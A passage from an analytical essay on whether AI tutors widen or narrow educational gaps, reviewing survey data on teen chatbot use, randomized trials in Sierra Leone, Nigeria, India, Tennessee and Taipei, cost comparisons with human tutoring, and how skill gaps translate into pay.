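Teenagers started using ChatGPT without schools having to text their parents, but they may have adopted it so quickly because a chatbot can also do their homework, while drop-in tutors and math software give them more work. Their quick adoption therefore doesn't show that AI has escaped the 5 percent problem.

Among teens who use AI for school, Britebound found that 61% use it to get answers to homework problems, 51% to explain difficult concepts, and 39% to make flashcards or practice questions. About 67% of all teens in the survey use AI for school, which allows a rough estimate of how many use it in each way:

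| Use for schoolwork | Share of all teens |
| --- | --- |
| Getting homework answers | About 41% |
| Explaining difficult concepts | About 34% |
| Making flashcards or practice questions | About 26% |

The share of teenagers who get explanations from AI, a third, is still far larger than the share who logged on to Aspire's tutors, so the claim that AI is different is partly right, even if only these uses count as instruction. But the comparison favors AI, because Aspire's figure comes from session records and Britebound's comes from teens' own reports. Britebound's figure also counts a teen who asked for one explanation last month the same as one who studies with a chatbot every evening. If only regular users were counted, AI tutoring could still have something like a 5 percent problem.

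At least 62% of the teens who used AI for explanations or another kind of support also used it to get answers, so surveys can't neatly divide students into those who learn with AI and those who outsource their work to it. Teachers' bans don't seem to separate these groups either. More than two in five students whose teachers strictly forbade AI still used it for schoolwork, most commonly to get answers.

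Pew found that poorer teens are nearly three times as likely as richer teens to do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, which is the most worrying figure for inequality. "Help" could mean patient explanations, so some of these students may be learning a good deal. But if they are all outsourcing their work, and each loses 0.19 SD as the Turkish students with an ordinary chatbot did, the average loss would be 0.038 SD among poorer teens and 0.013 SD among richer ones. The gap would widen by about 0.025 SD. That is much smaller than the losses in the Chinese study, but about twice the average gain across a whole school population that could come from students using Khan Academy as recommended.

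More educational uses, however, are more common among teens with more educated parents. Among teens who use AI in their personal lives, 52% of those whose parents hold advanced degrees use it to learn new things, compared with 41% of those whose parents don't have a four-year degree. High take-up among poorer teens could therefore raise c, the loss through outsourcing, more than it raises the hours they spend being taught. Many parents wouldn't notice, since 64% of American teens say they use chatbots but only about half of parents think their own teen does, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

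## How much weaker and stronger students learn from the same hours

Even if every student spent the same number of hours with an AI tutor and nobody used it to avoid work, the return per hour (r in the earlier accounting) would differ between students. In trials in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, stronger students gained more from an AI tutor. Other trials found roughly equal gains or were too small to show whether gains differed. The invented example in the earlier accounting instead gave disadvantaged students the higher return.

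### Why the return could rise or fall with achievement

Chatbots teach mostly through text, so weak readers take longer over each explanation and understand less of it. Prior knowledge matters too, since an explanation of percentages may be useless to a student who doesn't understand fractions. Asking for help also takes skill. A student who asks "why do you flip the second fraction?" tells the tutor much more about where they are stuck than one who says "I don't get it." Strong students may also be more used to working on a problem until they solve it.

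There are equally good reasons to expect weak students to gain more. Teachers usually follow a curriculum written for the whole grade, which may be years ahead of their weakest students, while a tutor can start at each student's level. Students who make more mistakes also get more corrections to learn from. Finally, the return depends on what the hour replaces:

return per hour = learning per hour with the tutor − learning per hour otherwise.

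Suppose a strong student learns 0.012 SD per hour with the tutor and 0.008 in class, while a weak student learns 0.007 with the tutor and 0.001 in class. The weak student learns less with the tutor than the strong student does, but gains more by switching from class to the tutor (0.006 SD per hour against 0.004), because the weak student was learning so little in class.

### A chatbot in math lessons in Sierra Leone

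*Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 seventh- and eighth-grade math classes at 12 government-supported schools. In late 2025, the researchers randomly chose about half of the classes in each school and grade to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that favors hints and questions over answers. The other classes had their usual lessons.

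Teachers in the Gemini classes were supposed to use it in two of their four weekly math periods for eight weeks, or 12 hours, but classes averaged about 15. Teachers introduced a topic, had pairs of students work on it with Gemini on a shared tablet or computer, and then led a class discussion. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini.

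Students in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 SD higher (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488), an estimated gain of 0.016 SD per hour. Because Gemini replaced ordinary math lessons, the hourly gain is how much more students learned than in a normal hour of math, which is the return as defined above.

The effect was larger by 0.195 SD for each SD of baseline achievement in math (95% confidence interval 0.074 to 0.315). In the earlier formula, effect = b + d × baseline, b is 0.250 and d is 0.195:

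| Baseline math score | Effect of Gemini, in SD | Effect per hour, at 15 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One SD above average | 0.445 | 0.030 |
| Average | 0.250 | 0.017 |
| One SD below average | 0.055 | 0.004 |

The gap between the students in the top and bottom rows therefore grows by 0.39 SD. The estimated effect falls to zero for students about 1.3 SD below average. Classmates spent roughly the same number of hours with Gemini unless they missed lessons, so most of the difference should come from how much they learned per hour.

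The gap within a typical class may have grown by less than 0.39 SD, for two reasons. First, the students' baseline scores had an SD of only about 0.85 on the scale used in the analysis, so the gap between students one SD above and below this group's average grew by about 0.33 SD. Second, Gemini raised scores by about 0.35 SD in grade 8 but lowered them by 0.08 SD in grade 7. Both grades took the same test, and the eighth graders presumably started with higher scores, so some of the widening could be between grades rather than between classmates.

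It isn't clear why weaker students gained so little. The LearnLM Team and Fab AI suspect low motivation, poor reading and unfamiliarity with computers. In focus groups, eleven teachers mentioned problems with reading or writing, and one described students calling for help "from all angles." But after adjusting for math scores, the researchers found that students with low reading scores gained about as much from Gemini as those with high ones. Nine teachers said they paired strong students with weak ones, and the weaker students may have relied on their partners to read, which would hide the effect of poor reading. The stronger partners may also have done most of the thinking, which alone would produce unequal gains.

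Outsourcing seems a less likely explanation. Students mainly sought answers in only 5% of conversations, weighted by length, and Gemini gave a direct solution in 2% of its messages. But the researchers couldn't link conversations to individual test scores, so weak students may have sought answers more often than these averages suggest.

Google was testing its own product, but the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, and the company would not have wanted to find a widening gap. Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), acknowledges that stronger students benefited most and says the tools need to help weaker students more.

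### English after school in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria. In 2024, the researchers held a lottery among first-year senior secondary students at nine public schools who had volunteered for an after-school English program. The winners could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. A teacher supplied the first prompt and kept them on topic.

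The program raised English scores by 0.24 SD. It also raised marks by 0.21 SD on the schools' own end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the sessions did. Students at every starting level gained, but those who started with better marks gained more.

Students from richer homes gained more too, by 0.113 SD for each point on an index of household goods, internet access, study space and parents' education. De Simone and colleagues suggest that students from poorer homes were slowed down because many had hardly used a computer before. If so, the difference might shrink in a longer program. Few trials of AI tutors measure family background.

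The comparison by sex showed the opposite pattern. Girls had lower marks than boys before the program but gained 0.42 SD more from it. The researchers warn that this result seems to depend partly on one girls-only school with low initial marks, so something about that school could explain it. The average effect on the full test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, depends heavily on the largest school. Without that school, which had about a third of the students, the effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD.

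This trial is weaker evidence about how much students gain per hour than the one in Sierra Leone. Students with better earlier marks attended more sessions, so part of their larger gain came from extra hours. Also, only 64% of the lottery winners and 50% of the losers took the final test. De Simone and colleagues show that the average gain remains under pessimistic assumptions about the missing students, but this doesn't show that the differences between groups would too.

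### Slower progress or less from each step

A student can have a low return per hour by getting through less material or by learning less from the same material:

return per hour = skills mastered per hour × gain per skill mastered.

Research on Khan Academy suggests that pace matters a good deal. *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026), by Eames, Brunskill and colleagues, analyzed records from about 200,000 American students who used the website between 2021 and 2023. They worked on prepared exercises with feedback, not with a chatbot, and averaged only about six hours a year. According to *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills*, a Stanford University interview with Brunskill, students who used the site more had slightly higher test scores, and the relationship was roughly linear.

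When the researchers measured use by skills mastered instead of time spent, stronger and weaker students benefited more equally. This suggests that stronger students gained more per hour largely because they mastered more skills per hour. For example, if a strong student masters four skills per hour, a weak student masters two, and each skill adds 0.002 SD for both, the strong student gains 0.008 SD per hour and the weak student 0.004. Pace may not explain the whole difference, because the benefits were more equal but not necessarily equal.

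These results don't come from a randomized trial. In *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, Yamkovenko points out that teachers, rather than students, usually decide how much time a class spends on the software. This makes it less of a problem that keen students might choose to use it more, but good teachers may use the software more and also teach better in other ways. The researchers tried to account for this by following students over several years. Yamkovenko works for Khan Academy, and Brunskill sits on one of its advisory boards.

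*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports a similar pattern in college chemistry, based on more than 612,000 student interactions with online course materials. Students with weak math preparation started out knowing much less but learned at nearly the same rate as the others. Analyses of this kind usually measure learning per exercise, not per hour, so the weaker students may have needed longer for each exercise.

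Brunskill advises teachers to aim for a set amount of progress rather than a set number of minutes. That would help keep gaps from growing, but it means giving slower students more time. In the example above, the weak student needs 12 hours to master what the strong student masters in six, and the school has to take the extra six hours from something else.

### Which equal gains are convincing

The best evidence that weak students can keep up comes from Mindspark, a computer-assisted learning program in India. Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian (2019) held a lottery among about 600 students, most of them in grades 6 to 9, for free places at after-school centers in Delhi. The average sixth grader was about two and a half grades behind in math. Students spent half of each 90-minute session on the software, which gave them a diagnostic test and then set exercises at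 their level, and the other half in small groups with a teaching assistant. In four and a half months, the program raised scores by 0.37 SD in math and 0.23 SD in Hindi, according to De Simone and colleagues' review of earlier trials.

Weak and strong students gained about the same amount from the program, so it didn't narrow the gap between them. Weak students' relative gains were much greater, as Muralidharan and colleagues note, because the weakest third of students who lost the lottery made almost no measurable progress over those months. But if weak students would gain nothing without the program and strong students would gain 0.20 SD, adding 0.37 SD to both brings their gains to 0.37 and 0.57 SD, and the gap still widens by 0.20 SD. Mindspark would have narrowed the gap only if weak students had attended more or if the centers had admitted only them.

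Mindspark's trial could still have missed a small difference. For a trial that assigns half of its students at random, the margin of error on d is roughly

4 × s ÷ √n,

where n is the number of students tested and s is the SD of their final scores after allowing for baseline scores. With about 530 students and s at 0.75, which is a typical value, the margin is 0.13. The Mindspark result is therefore decent evidence against a difference as large as the 0.195 in Sierra Leone, but not against one half that size.

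A British trial is much less informative. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested Medly, an AI tutor for GCSEs, the exams English students take at about 16. Students with Medly had one half-hour activity a week for four weeks, while the control group spent the same time revising with other resources. Medly raised scores by 0.33 SD. The gain was 0.28 SD for students eligible for the Pupil Premium (extra school funding for disadvantaged children) and 0.35 SD for the others.

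The confidence interval for the difference between these two groups runs from −2.25 to 3.39 marks, while Medly's overall effect was 2.56 marks. Medly could therefore have helped either group far more than the other. In addition, almost a third of the students missed the final test. Harrison and colleagues rightly say only that they found no clear evidence of a difference.

Medly's effect works out to about 0.16 SD per hour, ten times the figure for Gemini in Sierra Leone. The two figures aren't comparable because Medly's test covered only the topic that students had been revising, whereas half of the test in Sierra Leone covered broader or earlier material. Returns per hour are therefore useful for comparing students within a trial, but not for comparing trials.

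*Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 randomized trials in American schools. The programs were older tutoring software that tracks what a student knows and adjusts each step to match. The average effect was 0.27 SD across all the trials, 0.27 SD in studies of low achievers, and 0.22 SD in studies of students in general.

This looks like a small advantage for weak students, but it comes from comparing studies that used different software and tests. Measuring effects in standard deviations also makes gains look larger in the studies of low achievers, because their scores vary less. An earlier review cited by Leite and colleagues found an effect of −0.18 SD for low achievers and 0.04 SD for students in general.

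Their other comparisons are too imprecise to use, because the confidence intervals include both serious harm and very large benefits. The effect was 0.23 SD (−0.77 to 1.24) in studies of students with little prior knowledge and 0.30 SD (−0.37 to 0.98) for students in poverty.

A newer Khan Academy trial in India found larger gains. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) report in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* that math scores rose by almost half an SD over 31 weeks, after supervision increased use from 7 to 47 minutes a week. The trial took place in government boarding schools (83, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening Implementation of Computer-assisted Learning (CAL) to Improve Student Math Outcomes*). The gains were "broad-based across achievement levels," which suggests that weak students benefited too but doesn't show that all levels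 gained equally.

If advantaged students use tutors more, as in the earlier accounting, disadvantaged students have to learn much more per hour than they do to keep up. Neither Mindspark nor the pooled American trials show a difference nearly that large.

### Whether matching the work to the student explains the difference

The results may conflict because weak students keep up when a program gives them work at their own level, and fall behind when everyone studies the same topic. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested part of this idea in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same lessons and AI tutor. For a random half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each practice problem. It estimated what each student had mastered from signs such as the number of serious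 attempts and the quality of their questions to the tutor. The other students got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard.

On a written exam without AI, students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained 0.008 SD. The second estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be a gain or loss of about 0.2 SD. The difference between the two groups is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066). Students at less selective schools also seemed to gain more, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

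The adaptive sequence may not have increased how much students learned per hour. Students who used it completed about as many problems as those who didn't, but spent more time on them and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues estimate that this extra effort accounts for almost all of the gain, though they caution that students who try harder may differ in other ways. Well-chosen problems may have helped beginners mainly by keeping them from giving up.

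The other trials also fit the explanation:

| Program | How students got their work | Who gained more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini in Sierra Leone | Teacher set one topic for the class | Stronger students |
| Copilot in Nigeria | Each session had one topic from the curriculum | Stronger students |
| Mindspark in Delhi | Software set exercises after a diagnostic test | Neither, as far as the trial could tell |
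| Adaptive problems in Taipei | Algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem | Probably beginners |

Gemini and Copilot could adjust their explanations to a student, but they could not replace the day's topic with one from three grades earlier. One teacher in Sierra Leone described the instruction given when Gemini moved from whole numbers to angles: "Go back. Type back the topic we are on." Another said some students didn't know their multiplication tables. A tutor that keeps such students on ratios because the class is studying ratios loses much of the advantage of individual teaching.

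I think matching is probably part of the explanation, but I can't be confident from only four programs that also differ in many other ways. Mindspark students had a human assistant for half of each session and mostly answered set questions, while students using Gemini and Copilot had to hold a typed conversation. Only the Taipei trial assigned matching at random, and it compared two ways of ordering problems within a course, so it didn't test grade-level work against work from years earlier. The LearnLM Team and Fab AI doubt that better personalization alone will help students who start behind, and expect that they will also have to change the lessons and the support around the tutor. A better test would give all students the same tutor for the same hours and randomly assign some to the class topic and others to work at their own level.

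The results of such a test would depend on the exam used. Mindspark's gains in math came mostly on questions below the students' grade level, because those were the questions they had practiced. A student who spends a term catching up on fractions may learn far more than one who sits through algebra without understanding it, and still do no better on the algebra exam used for admission to their next school.

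## What required sessions, teachers and human tutors change

Schools control much of what determines who gains from an AI tutor. They can set aside time for it, so that use doesn't depend on how motivated students or their parents are. They can also reserve it for students who are behind and put an adult in the room, which makes it harder for students to have a chatbot do the work. A large trial in Tennessee used an AI tutor in sessions with all three features, but most students still rarely talked to it.

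### Two years of remedial math

From 2024 to 2026, Oreopoulos and Low worked with 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, which includes Chattanooga. Students who were behind in math already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with exercises matched to each student's latest test scores. Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and gave hints and questions instead of answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other math software.

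Assignment to Khan Academy raised math scores by about 0.06 SD per school year. The estimate was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when students practiced more, but the difference could easily be due to chance. These averages include students who caught up and left the remedial sessions, about 40% of the sample by the final term. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in because dropping them would have removed the students who responded best to the program.

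In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers a larger figure of 0.14 SD, which he describes as the gain for students who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year. The figure is actually the second-year effect divided by the share of the time that assigned students spent in the sessions, about 61%. It is too high if students keep some of the benefit after they leave.

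Required sessions got students to practice, but for much less than the scheduled time of more than two hours a week. Students averaged about 30 minutes, or 45 minutes in the second year among those still attending, partly because schools shortened or canceled sessions for tests, assemblies and staff absences.

Sessions did not produce much conversation with the tutor. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most of the messages required little thought:

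| Type of message | Share of messages |
| --- | --- |
| Short answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24% |
| Math question or step of reasoning | 15% |
| Minimal reply, such as "idk", or request for the answer | 13% |
| Off topic | 9% |

Students' short replies may not be a bad sign, since Khanmigo's questions call for them. But many students tried to get Khanmigo to give them the answer and largely stopped using it when it refused, according to *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026).

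### Why practice gets the credit

No group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the results can't separate the effect of the tutor from that of the exercises. Oreopoulos and Low credit the exercises mainly because the gains were about what earlier research on Khan Academy would predict without AI. Students gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice, while the earlier study by Eames, Brunskill and colleagues found about 0.005 on average and 0.009 in classrooms where students turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. There was also little conversation with Khanmigo that could explain the gains, since the median student messaged it in only 14% of exercise sessions.

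Another piece of their evidence is weaker. Among students assigned to Khan Academy, those who mastered one more skill per week scored 0.015 SD higher at the end of the term, while those who chatted more with Khanmigo scored no higher once the researchers accounted for skills mastered. But if Khanmigo helps students master skills, accounting for skills would hide that benefit. The students who chat most may also be the most stuck. Barshay's summary that the tutor "didn't add anything" is plausible, but the trial can't establish it.

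Practice alone can't fully explain Khan Academy's advantage either, because the other grades practiced too. The advantage may have come from giving every student exercises at the right level in every session, whereas the usual sessions varied from teacher to teacher. That would fit the earlier evidence that weak students need work matched to what they know. However, the test that measured the gains also set each student's starting point on Khan Academy, so the exercises may have suited that test unusually well. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from Tennessee's state test, which wasn't used to set those starting points.

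### Giving the program only to students who are behind

It is unclear whether the weakest students in the sessions gained more or less than the others. The estimated effect per term rose by 0.013 SD for each SD of baseline achievement, but the margin of error was about 0.08 SD, twice the average effect per term. The estimates for students who qualified for free or reduced-price meals were similar to those for other students, but they were also too imprecise to rule out a sizable difference.

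For the gap between remedial students and everyone else, these differences matter much less. A program that only students below grade level receive narrows that gap if it works at all, even if it helps the weakest of them least. Suppose a tutor favors stronger students, so that

effect = 0.10 + 0.04 × baseline.

An average student would gain 0.10 SD from it. The table shows what happens to the distance between weaker students and an average student, depending on who gets the tutor:

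| Baseline score | Gain, in SD | Change in gap if only weaker students get it | Change in gap if everyone gets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One SD below average | 0.06 | −0.06 | +0.04 |
| Two SD below average | 0.02 | −0.02 | +0.08 |

An AI tutor narrows the gap between strong and weak students when the school reserves it for the weaker ones. When everyone has the same tutor, the gap widens, as it did in the Sierra Leone trial, where whole classes used Gemini.

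The Tennessee students started about 0.8 SD below the average for their grade. If other students' scores didn't change, an extra 0.08 SD would close about a tenth of that gap in a year, on top of whatever the usual remedial sessions achieve.

Required sessions can also narrow the gap by family income. In the earlier example of 100 children, that gap widened because low scorers from richer families used the tutor twice as much as those from poorer ones. If the school instead required the same hours of every low scorer, and each gained 0.08 SD, poorer children would gain 0.048 SD on average and richer children 0.032 SD. The gap would narrow by only 0.016 SD, because many low scorers come from richer families and many poorer children are not low scorers.

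Targeting works only for things a school can withhold. A school can reserve a staffed session for students who are behind, but it can't stop stronger students from learning with a free chatbot at home. The session also takes time from other instruction. In Tennessee it replaced other remedial math, but a school that took the time from science or reading might narrow one gap and widen another.

### Getting students to use the help

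An AI tutor that withholds answers keeps students from outsourcing their work to it, but they can ignore it or open a different chatbot. Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 studies of AI in education, including one of an adaptive math platform after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on text problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, and they also did worse on the text problems in supervised tests. Supervised practice, or problems that are harder to paste, may therefore limit outsourcing more than a tutor that withholds answers.

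Refusing to give the answer right away can also make a tutor less useful. In an American trial that Walker and colleagues review, college students who immediately received the correct answer and an explanation learned more than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. This conflicts with the Turkish high school experiment, in which a chatbot that gave hints did less harm than an ordinary one. The results may differ because paid adult participants read explanations that teenagers doing homework would skip.

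Another approach is to give students a reason to understand their mistakes. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tried this with more than 6,000 students in the same Tennessee district. In March 2026, students spent one class period watching a short math video and practicing on a website built for the experiment. After a mistake, a random half had an AI tutor guide them through the problem, while the others saw a worked solution. Separately, a random half had to follow a mastery rule: they had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. A week later, the students took a four-question test, half on the topic they had practiced and half on another.

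Without AI, the mastery rule led students to complete almost five more questions on the first exercise and made them 29 percentage points more likely to get three in a row right, but a week later they did no better than students without the rule. Some may have gotten three in a row right by guessing, or by recognizing the type of question without understanding it. AI help without the rule made no clear difference either.

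Combining AI with the mastery rule was more promising. Among students who had to follow the rule, 40% of those with AI correctly answered the test question based on the first exercise, compared with 37% of those without AI. The difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065) and was the most encouraging of several results. It is small, but practice without AI or the rule had added only about 4 percentage points on that exercise.

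AI help made a bigger difference during practice. When students following the mastery rule made a mistake, AI help raised the chance that their next answer was correct by 8.5 percentage points. But it added almost three minutes to the time they took to reach their next correct answer, so they got through less material. Weak students make the most mistakes, so in a fixed class period they would presumably fall furthest behind in the material they cover. Four questions are too few to show whether weak or strong students learned more.

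Khan Academy made similar changes to Khanmigo in 2026. At the end of January, during the Tennessee trial, it set the chat window to open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent messages. A larger redesign reached American school districts in the summer. Barshay reports that the new Khanmigo offers little more than a hint before a student tries a problem, then appears after a wrong answer and works through the problem with the student. Schools can turn it off.

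Khan also plans to let a problem redone with Khanmigo's help count toward the correct answers a student needs. Under the mastery rule in the experiment, a mistake reset the count. Giving credit may persuade more students to use the tutor, but it could also reward them for clicking through its help without thinking.

Khan Academy has so far described the results of its changes only in general terms. Its *Learning in the Open* says that about 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it, and mentions "promising early findings" on whether students can solve the next problem on their own, without giving figures. Its *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice* reports preliminary signs of more engagement. Even a large improvement on the next problem would be weak evidence of lasting learning. In the experiment with the mastery rule, the gain was 8.5 percentage points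 on the next attempt but only about 3 points a week later.

### What human tutors add

A tutor can help students persist without teaching them the subject. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two trials with 174 and 181 elementary school pupils, more than 80% of them from low-income families. All the pupils were supposed to have at least two half-hour sessions a week with an AI reading program. In each trial, a randomly chosen group also had a tutor, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. The tutors were after-school staff in one district and middle school students in the other.

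Without tutors, 61% of pupils in the first district and 53% in the second ever used the program, and they averaged about 2 and 5 minutes a week. Tutors added about 1 minute a week in the first district and 4 in the second, even though check-ins and reflection took almost half of each session. Reading scores did not improve. Over the whole study, tutors added only 22 minutes of use in the first district and 98 in the second. If pupils gained at the same rate as Tennessee students using Khan Academy, 98 minutes would add about 0.01 SD, far too little for such a small trial to detect.

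The reading trials lasted 14 to 31 weeks and had scheduled sessions, but pupils used the program in only four or five weeks on average. Those who did use it tended to have higher scores, so scheduled time alone did not remove the gap in take-up. In the Khan Academy trial in Indian boarding schools, by contrast, supervision led to much more use and large gains.

Human tutors have little time for each student, so schools also have to decide who gets it. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) studied one way to do this with 635 students at an American middle school. In the fall, everyone practiced math on IXL, a program that adapts to each student. In the spring, university students joined as tutors by video twice a week. They checked in on students who had scored below the median on the previous year's state test, for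 about 7.5 minutes each per session. Students above the median had to ask for help, and got one to three minutes.

Among students near the median, test score growth was higher in the spring than in the fall by 61% of the growth expected for their grade. Growth improved more for those whose tutors checked in on them than for those who had to ask (p = 0.065). Gurung and colleagues conclude that the policy narrowed the achievement gap. That is possible, but the evidence is weak:

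- Their most direct comparison found no clear difference at the median between checking in and waiting for requests. The sign that students further below it benefited more could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25).
- Every student got tutors in the spring, so no comparison group shows how scores would have changed without them. Fifth graders' average score rose by 13 points between winter and spring, against an expected 4, while sixth graders' rose by only 3. Something particular to the fifth grade may therefore explain part of the result.
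- On IXL itself the gap seems to have widened. Across the whole sample, tutoring went with about 8 more mastered skills for students above the median and 5.4 more for those below it.

Still, an earlier study by Gurung and colleagues offers some support for giving weaker students more attention. It matched similar students with and without human tutors and found that access to a tutor added 0.15 SD on the state test for those one SD below average. The students were not randomly assigned, but the variation in the effect with earlier scores was statistically significant.

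AI can also assist the tutor instead of the student. *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors during text chats. In spring 2024, about 1,000 elementary school students were randomly split into groups tutored with or without it. Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master their topic. The gain was largest, up to 9 points, among students with lower-rated and less experienced tutors. Tutors with the tool more often asked students to explain their thinking. As with customer support agents, AI assistance made the most difference for weaker workers, but here the gain went to the children they taught.

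AI tools don't always help weaker teachers. In a Turkish trial, Walker and colleagues found that giving secondary school teachers a general AI assistant had no clear effect on test scores overall, but students of teachers with below-median performance did worse. Teachers used the assistant mainly to produce teaching materials, which they accepted with few changes. Finding the flaws in a whole worksheet takes more expertise than judging a one-line suggestion during a tutoring conversation, and weaker teachers may have less of that expertise.

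A 2025 trial by Google and the education company Eedi suggests that students can learn from conversations with an AI when those conversations take place. In the trial, 165 British teenagers chatted with a human tutor, chatted with Google's LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision, or received prewritten hints. The supervising tutors approved about three quarters of the AI's messages with little or no editing. On the next topic, success rates were 66% after AI tutoring, 61% after human tutoring and 56% after hints. The platform opened these chats when a student's answer revealed a misconception, so the trial avoided the obstacle that limited Khanmigo.

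### What the money buys

Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15 per student per year in Tennessee. Oreopoulos and Low compare it with intensive human tutoring, which raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations (SD) a year but often costs several thousand dollars per student. If tutoring costs $3,000 and adds 0.3 SD, each 0.1 SD costs $1,000. If Khan Academy with Khanmigo adds 0.08 SD for $15, the same 0.1 SD costs about $19.

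The comparison favors software less than it seems to, because a school can't buy five licenses for one student and get five times the gain. A student who is 0.8 SD behind might recover a quarter to a half of that gap in a year with a human tutor, and a tenth with the software. The cheaper program may not be enough for a student with only a year or two left before an important exam.

The $15 also excludes pay for the supervising adult, whom the district already employed. If a school had to create the sessions and paid one adult $30 an hour to supervise six students for 90 hours a year, supervision would cost $450 per student, 30 times as much as the license. The students would presumably gain more than 0.08 SD, because that figure measures only the improvement over other remedial sessions. But most of the money would go to the adult, so cheap AI alone would not make this kind of instruction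 cheap.

Combining human tutors with software could reduce the cost of tutoring. Gurung and colleagues cite a year-long randomized trial in which students alternated between days with a human tutor and days with software. This schedule cost about 30% less than continuous tutoring and raised state test scores by 0.23 SD, compared with 0.26 SD for continuous tutoring in an earlier trial. If the two trials are comparable, that is about a quarter more learning per dollar.

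### Which schools can supply the supervision

If better-off schools are more likely to provide staffed sessions, cheap AI tutors could widen gaps between schools even if they narrow gaps within each school. Walker and colleagues found little evidence on whether AI reduces or reinforces inequality, and they call for research on how access to effective tools varies across schools.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Staffing is an obvious obstacle for poorer schools. In a 2002 study of New York State, Hamilton Lankford, Susanna Loeb and James Wyckoff found that poor and low-achieving students, especially in cities, often had the least qualified teachers. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low had to exclude one school because staffing problems had left it without a functioning remedial program, so their results apply to schools that could run the sessions. Robinson and colleagues found that the benefit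 of having tutors varied between sites, with little or no increase in use at several.

Supervision is possible despite poverty, however. The government-supported schools in Sierra Leone spent more time with Gemini than the researchers had planned, and Indian government boarding schools had some of the highest use in these trials. Both had help from outside organizations, and schools without it might not do as well. Governments can also direct more money to weaker students, as in Tennessee, where the remedial sessions existed before the AI tutor was introduced. A district that already pays for such sessions can add the software for little more than the price of a license, but other districts would have to find the staff first.

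## How skills turn into jobs and pay when AI is widespread

Even if schools can staff these sessions and AI tutors narrow the skill gap between richer and poorer children, the gap in their adult incomes may not shrink. Income also depends on how much employers will pay for a skill, whom they hire, and who can get into an occupation, and AI could change all three.

### The price of a skill

In the simplest case,

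pay gap = skill gap × price of skill,

where the price is the extra pay that goes with one more SD of skill. The estimate that Kraft cites, a 2% rise in lifetime earnings for a gain of 0.20 SD, implies a price of about 10% per SD. Suppose poorer children are 0.8 SD behind richer ones and a tutor reduces this to 0.7 SD. At the old price, the pay gap falls from 8% to 7%. If AI makes the skill more valuable and its price rises to 15%, the pay gap grows to 10.5% despite the tutoring. If the price drops to 5%, the pay gap shrinks to 3.5%, but the 0.1 SD that poorer children caught up is then worth only half as much to them.

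The price of a skill is most likely to fall when AI can supply the skill itself. A model that can teach a pupil to write a clear business letter can also write the letter. The price can also fall because more people have the skill. If an AI tutor teaches one pupil to program, that pupil may earn a programmer's salary, but if it teaches millions, employers will have many more programmers to choose from. Estimates like the one Kraft cites may therefore overstate the value of a gain that everybody gets.

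Automation can raise or lower the pay of people whose tasks it takes over. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect depends on which tasks remain. Most occupations combine tasks that need training with tasks that almost anyone can do, and a worker must be able to do everything that machines don't. Pay tends to rise when machines take over the simple tasks, because the remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify for it. It tends to fall when machines take over the expert tasks, because more people qualify.

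Computers did both between 1980 and 2018:

| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work that computers took over | Basic bookkeeping | Compiling inventories, computing prices |
| Work that remained | Solving problems, making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing goods |
| American jobs | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |
| Typical hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

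Inventory clerks earned slightly more than accounting clerks in 1980 and about a third less in 2018.

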